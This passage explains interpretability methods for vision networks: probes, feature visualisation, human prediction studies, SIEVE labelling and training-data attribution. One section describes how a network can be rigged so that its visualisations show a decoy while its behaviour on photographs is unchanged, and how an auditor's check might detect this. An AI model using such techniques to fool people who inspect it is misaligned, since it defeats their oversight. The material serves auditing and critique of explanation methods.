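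The generated picture is darker than the lightest real garments. The probe's reading rose by 0.5 but the picture's measured lightness rose by 0.1, so only a fifth of the apparent gain is real. If the probe's errors on held-out garments have a standard deviation of 0.06, an error of 0.4 is more than six times that. The search has therefore found a kind of picture on which the probe fails, although the probe works well on photographs. Without measuring the picture's lightness, an experimenter might conclude that the network's representation of lightness extends beyond its training data.

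Other combinations would lead to different conclusions. In the table, all values are hypothetical and the training maximum is still 0.8.

| Probe's reading | Measured lightness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | The search mostly exploited errors in the probe |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | The probe still works on a picture lighter than any training garment |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | The probe works, and real garments of the same lightness are available for comparison |
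| 0.5 | 0.9 | The probe underestimates lightness in this picture |

The probe's reading may match the measured lightness of a generated picture because the probe responds to mean intensity, which may have risen along with lightness. To check this, it helps to find real garments with the same measured lightness as the picture but a different mean intensity, and see whether the probe's readings for them also match the measurement.

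The training maximum is also unreliable, because one odd photograph can set it. With thresholded lightness it may be close to 1, since a garment whose pixels are nearly all above the threshold scores nearly 1. No generated picture could then fall much above the range. Percentiles within each class are more useful, because a lightness of 0.7 might be ordinary for a T-shirt but higher than that of 99 per cent of ankle boots.

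A picture can also have an ordinary lightness but look nothing like a garment. A checkerboard of pixels at 1.0 and 0.2 has a lightness of 0.5 at a threshold of 0.5, which could well be the middle of the training range. But its neighbouring pixels differ by 0.8, far more than they usually do in a photograph of clothing. Measuring the average difference between neighbouring pixels, along with the mean and contrast, would show that the checkerboard is unusual.

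Another test of realism uses hidden-layer activations. The experimenter measures the distance from the generated picture to its nearest training garment in activation space, and compares it with the usual distance between a held-out garment and its nearest training garment. If held-out garments are typically 3 units away and the generated picture is 12 units away, the probe is being applied in a region where it had almost no training examples. This test is less independent than the pixel measurements because it uses the same network as the search.

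### Which pictures help people predict a unit's response

Most units have no known formula, so researchers have instead tested pictures of them by checking whether the pictures help people predict which new images activate the unit. The main experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2023 and used versions of the visualisation method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017. They don't cover newer methods such as MACO and VITAL.

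Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict which images activate units in GoogLeNet (Inception V1), an ImageNet classifier. In the main version of the experiment, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. The references were either photographs or synthetic images. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. To make the task as easy as possible, one photograph came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

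Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| One strongest image only, second experiment | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |

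Participants without any reference images did little better than guessing. Synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more, and in the first experiment people also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and results did not differ significantly between units picked for their especially clear synthetic images and units chosen at random.

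Photographs have an advantage in this task because the new images are photographs too. If all nine references show yellow buses and one of the new images is a yellow bus, a participant can answer correctly without knowing whether the unit responds to yellow, windows or buses. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that the purpose of an explanation is to predict how a unit behaves on natural images. That is a fair defence of the test as a measure of prediction, but it doesn't settle which kind of picture better isolates a single property such as colour.

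### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tried to test whether synthetic images isolate what causes a unit's activation. If they do, they should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes that activation.

The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a unit in the same network and made two copies of each, with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered in each copy. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Fifty crowdworkers saw each of the five sets of references, and the two lead researchers also did every trial as experts.

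| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Some of each | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

References of any kind raised crowdworkers' accuracy by a modest seven percentage points or so over having none, and the kind made no significant difference. A simple rule that always picks the copy whose covered area had less pixel variation scores 63 per cent without using any references.

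Crowdworkers also agreed with each other less when they saw synthetic images. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.14 with synthetic references and 0.33 with photographs. They were equally accurate with both. The lower agreement may mean that different people see different things in the same synthetic image.

This experiment cannot test a unit that measures only mean intensity or only red's share of total intensity. Zimmermann and colleagues filled each square with the average colour of the pixels it covered, which leaves the sum of each colour channel unchanged, so both copies match the original on both measures. Such a unit would respond equally to both copies, and the question would have no right answer.

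Covering part of a light garment with the square can even raise its thresholded lightness instead of lowering it. If the square covers equal numbers of pixels at 1.0 and 0.2, it replaces them all with 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, half of the covered pixels were bright before, and all are bright afterwards. To test whether people understand a lightness unit, the experimenter should show them two copies of a garment with the same mean intensity but different thresholded lightness, and ask which one activates the unit more.

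### More models and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the easier task, which uses two different photographs, on nine networks. These ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed every quality check.

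GoogLeNet, then almost ten years old, was at least as easy to interpret as any other network. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 per cent for every network. Synthetic images were less helpful for all of them. They worked better for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, presumably because an optimiser finds fewer misleading patterns there, but photographs were still far more helpful even for that version.

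The high scores depended on extreme images. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the photographs that activated a unit most and least with slightly less extreme ones, around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. People could recognise the images a unit responds to most, but had learned little about its ordinary behaviour. Dalal and colleagues found the same weakness when they looked beyond the top images of their scene classifier.

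Human testing is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. They published their data so that others could develop automatic scores that agree with human judgement. Two simple candidates, how concentrated a unit's activation is within the image and how rarely the unit is active, did not predict how well people understood the unit.

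A simple program can score how well a unit tracks lightness, without any human data. It draws random pairs of garments from the same class, computes the lightness of each, and counts how often the lighter one activates the unit more. A score of 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The program can use pairs from the middle of the range as well as the extremes, so it tests the ordinary behaviour that people failed to predict. The score measures whether a particular explanation is accurate, not whether people understand the unit.

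### Images that mislead

A network can be built to produce false visualisations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit to Inception V1 that gives a unit one behaviour on photographs and another on the images that arise during activation maximisation. Let F be the activation of the original unit and D that of a decoy, both zero or more. Let E be the output of a classifier that returns 0 for a photograph and 1 for an image from the optimiser. With a constant k larger than F or D can ever be, one way to write the new unit is

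A = max(0, F − kE) + max(0, D − k(1 − E)).

If F = 3, D = 7 and k = 100, the unit outputs 3 + 0 = 3 for a photograph and 0 + 7 = 7 for an optimiser's image. Visualising the unit therefore shows what activates the decoy, which can be anything, including the Mona Lisa. In the experiment, the classifier told the two kinds of image apart 99.49 per cent of the time, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

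A second trick needs no separate classifier, because optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added components to a ResNet-50. These output zero until the activation passes the highest value found on real images. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, although their responses to photographs and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

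The check with a computed property would catch many such manipulations. If F measures lightness and the decoy prefers dark stripes, the optimised picture would have a high activation but a low measured lightness, while real garments would show the expected relationship. The mismatch wouldn't show whether someone had tampered with the network or the optimiser had found an ordinary error. Stopping the search at the highest activation in the training set would defeat the second trick but not the first, because the classifier responds to the kind of image, not the strength of the activation.

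Ordinary networks also contain units that never activate on real images. In a standard ResNet-50, 156 channels, or 0.69 per cent, do not activate on any image in the ImageNet training set. Generated visualisations of these channels look much like those of other channels, so they don't help identify the inactive ones. Searching the training set for top-activating images would identify them immediately, because their highest activation is zero.

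### Do networks process both kinds of image alike?

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for signs of a similar split in an unmodified Inception V1. They generated an image for each class and, at each layer, compared the units it activated with those activated by photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the usual value for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the value for photographs of different classes.

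Through the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that an image generated for "crocodile" was about as similar to photographs of crocodiles as photographs of flowers or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that the network reaches a similar answer for both kinds of image by largely different paths, which casts doubt on using generated images to explain how the network processes photographs.

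The result may exaggerate the difference in early layers, because these respond heavily to colour, contrast and texture, and the generated images have unusual values of all three. A photograph with its colours shifted in the same way might differ just as much from ordinary photographs in these layers. Two photographs of the same class may also be only slightly more similar there than photographs of different classes, in which case 0 and 1 on the scale are close together. Matching the photographs' mean intensity, contrast and colour proportions to those of the generated images would show how much of the gap comes from these simple properties.

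The experiment also doesn't apply directly to a lightness probe on an early layer. Its images were generated to maximise class scores at the end of the network, so nothing required their early activations to resemble those of real photographs. A better test would compare images generated from the probe itself with real garments of equal measured lightness.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that one can infer very little about a function from its extremes. For example, two probes on a two-pixel image might compute 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both reach their maximum of 1 on a white image and their minimum of 0 on a black one, so visualising them gives identical results. But if the first pixel is white and the second is black, the first probe outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

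The general theorem covers neural networks. Someone who knows only which images give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, can guess the midpoint for every other image and be wrong by at most half the range. No rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule there is a network with the same extremes for which the rule's prediction is off by at least half the range on some image.

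This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the 82 per cent accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured with synthetic images. The unit may be easier to predict on typical photographs than on the images the proof allows. In practice, researchers should measure the probe on many images between the extremes.

### How newer methods respond

Two of the methods described earlier address parts of this criticism. MACO gives its images the average wave magnitudes of natural photographs, which removes one of the easiest ways to tell generated images from photographs. A classifier trained on older visualisations might fail to recognise MACO's images as generated, though someone trying to deceive an auditor could train a new classifier on them.

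*VITAL* addresses the finding about different paths more directly, because it makes the activations in several layers match those of real images. But because the method optimizes for this match, finding it wouldn't be independent evidence that the network processes the generated image normally. A fairer test would compare layers that the method did not match, or the positions of activations within each channel, which *VITAL* ignores.

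Neither change removes the mathematical limit, since a more natural image at the maximum is still only one point.

Geirhos and colleagues think visualisation could still be useful, and suggest building networks whose units behave more simply. As a first step, they compared how much the gradient changed direction during the ascent with how well people had understood the same units. Units with a straighter path over the first two steps were easier to understand, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human score. Over all 512 steps, the correlation was only −0.13 and not significant. They call this evidence very preliminary.

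### Generated images and real examples of the same probe

The human studies mostly tested single units. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared generated images with real examples for concept probes, and judged generated images more favourably than the human studies had. They found that activation maximisation consistently revealed when a probe relied on the concept's surroundings. Real examples gave a general impression of the concept but were less effective at revealing this reliance.

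Part of the difference arises because they ranked only the 100 test pictures that contained the object, so every real example for "car" showed a car. Roads and buildings were visible too, but a reader would expect them around cars. Ranking pictures without cars would have been a harder test, and the false alarms described earlier are essentially results of that test. If a car probe gives a high reading on a picture of an empty road, the problem is visible without a generated image.

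Generated images also missed a cue. For "building", many probes responded to the upper corners of the picture, probably because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this with a map that divides the probe's output among the positions in a layer. For a position p in a layer with N positions, the contribution is

b/N + (the sum over all channels c of v at (c, p) × h at (c, p)),

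where v holds the probe's weights, h the activations and b the constant. The contributions add up to the probe's output exactly. Their published maps leave out the negative ones to make the picture clearer.

The map would be useful alongside the lightness check. In the hypothetical example with a reading of 0.9 and a measured lightness of 0.5, it might show that positions over the garment contribute 0.5 and those over the background 0.4. The experimenter would then know to look in the background for the pattern that raised the reading. A real garment with a lightness of 0.5 makes a good comparison because its background should contribute almost nothing. The separation between garment and background is only approximate in deep layers, where each position takes input from a large part of the picture.

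### Generated concept sets

Generated pictures can also serve as the examples that define a concept. A researcher can use a text-to-image model to produce pictures with and without stripes, then fit a concept vector to the two sets. This takes less work than collecting photographs, but the vector may partly reflect the generator's style.

Real photographs have the same problem in a milder form. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, first tried concept examples from Broden, the annotated collection that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used. The resulting probes didn't work well on ordinary ImageNet images, so they built new example sets from ImageNet. Since switching between collections of photographs can cause this problem, the effect of switching to generated pictures needs checking too.

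A researcher can compare generated pictures with real ones by fitting one vector to each set and testing both vectors on both kinds of picture. Suppose the vector fitted to generated pictures has an R² of 0.9 on generated pictures and 0.3 on real ones, while the vector fitted to real pictures has an R² of 0.8 on both. The generated set then contains a shortcut that the real pictures don't share. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is harder to interpret. If it is 0.6, for example, two vectors fitted to different halves of the real set might be no more similar than that.

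For Fashion-MNIST, generated images would also have to be converted to small greyscale negatives, so the lightness of each result should be calculated with the formula, not inferred from the prompt. Editing images of real garments, as described earlier, is simpler and introduces fewer other changes.

### Checking a unit's label on generated pictures

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use images from a text-to-image model to test labels for single units. Their method, SIEVE, first selects units that respond strongly to a few images and weakly to most. It then groups each unit's top-activating images and uses CLIP to suggest labels for each group. Finally, it generates images from each label and measures the activation rate, the share of these images that activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of the images in the original dataset did.

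For one unit in a ResNet-18, the top images suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures generated from the first label had an activation rate of 0.26, compared with 0.98 for the second. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that the first label is wrong.

However, the first label is probably relevant. An image from the original dataset has only a 1 per cent chance of passing the threshold, so 0.26 is 26 times the normal rate. Pictures of small round beards may often contain some curly hair. The normal rate may also differ for generated pictures. The researchers could check this by generating pictures from unrelated labels.

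On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for CLIP-Dissect, the method that produced the colour labels in vision transformers. Much of this lead arises because SIEVE discards every label that scores below the initial average and then computes the average again. Without this verification stage, its average was 72.9 per cent, which is still higher than CLIP-Dissect's, though SIEVE also leaves out units that are too unselective by its criteria.

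The scores fall when the generator's pictures don't resemble the network's usual input. SIEVE averaged 75.5 per cent for a network trained on satellite images and 84.4 per cent for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures differed visibly from real satellite images in perspective and texture.

SIEVE is also poorly suited to properties that come in degrees. It keeps a unit only if its 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times its median activation. A unit that measured lightness perfectly might have a median activation of 0.4 and a 99th percentile of 0.9. The ratio is only 2.25, so SIEVE would discard the unit as having no clear function.

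The activation rate also covers only pictures that match the label, so it leaves out the false detections that Dalal and colleagues counted. For a colour label, plotting activation against measured colour proportion, as suggested earlier, would show false detections too.

### Tracing a concept back to its training images

A top-activating example is an image that the trained network responds to strongly, but the network may not have learned the concept from that image. Konz and colleagues looked for the images that the network learned the concept from with TRAK, which uses gradients to estimate how much each training image influenced a model's output. They treated the early part of a classifier and a concept probe as one model, and averaged each training image's influence over many test images.

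The classifiers, ResNet-18 networks trained on a tenth of ImageNet, reached about 45 per cent accuracy. The two concepts were "snake" and the boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, such as fur against a plain background. For snakes, the most influential images had snake-like textures in an early layer and showed whole snakes in deeper layers. When the researchers forced the probe to use only a few activations, many of the most influential images had a honeycomb texture similar to scales.

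Konz and colleagues then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. Even removing 10,000 images, about 8 per cent of the training set, didn't change the probes' accuracy. They conclude that a network learns a concept from many images rather than depending on a few special ones.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The boundary concept had only 20 test images, so accuracy could change only in steps of five percentage points, and smaller effects would not show up. More importantly, the researchers removed images from the classifier's training set but not from the probe's, so the new snake probes still learned from over 2,000 snake pictures. These probes may have learned to detect snakes from general features of texture and shape, even if the retrained network had learned less about snakes.

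Because lightness is calculated by a formula, an experimenter can use it to choose which training images to remove. One classifier could train on all the garments and another only on those with a lightness below 0.6. Fitting probes to both networks with garments from the full range would show whether training on the lighter garments affected how well the layer represents lightness. Generating an image from each probe and measuring its lightness would show whether the second network can still guide a search beyond 0.6. A third classifier, trained with the same number of garments removed at random, would control for the smaller amount of data.

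The same experiment needs an untrained network for comparison. If a probe detects the property equally well in that network, no training image is responsible for it, although an attribution method would still rank some images as the most influential.
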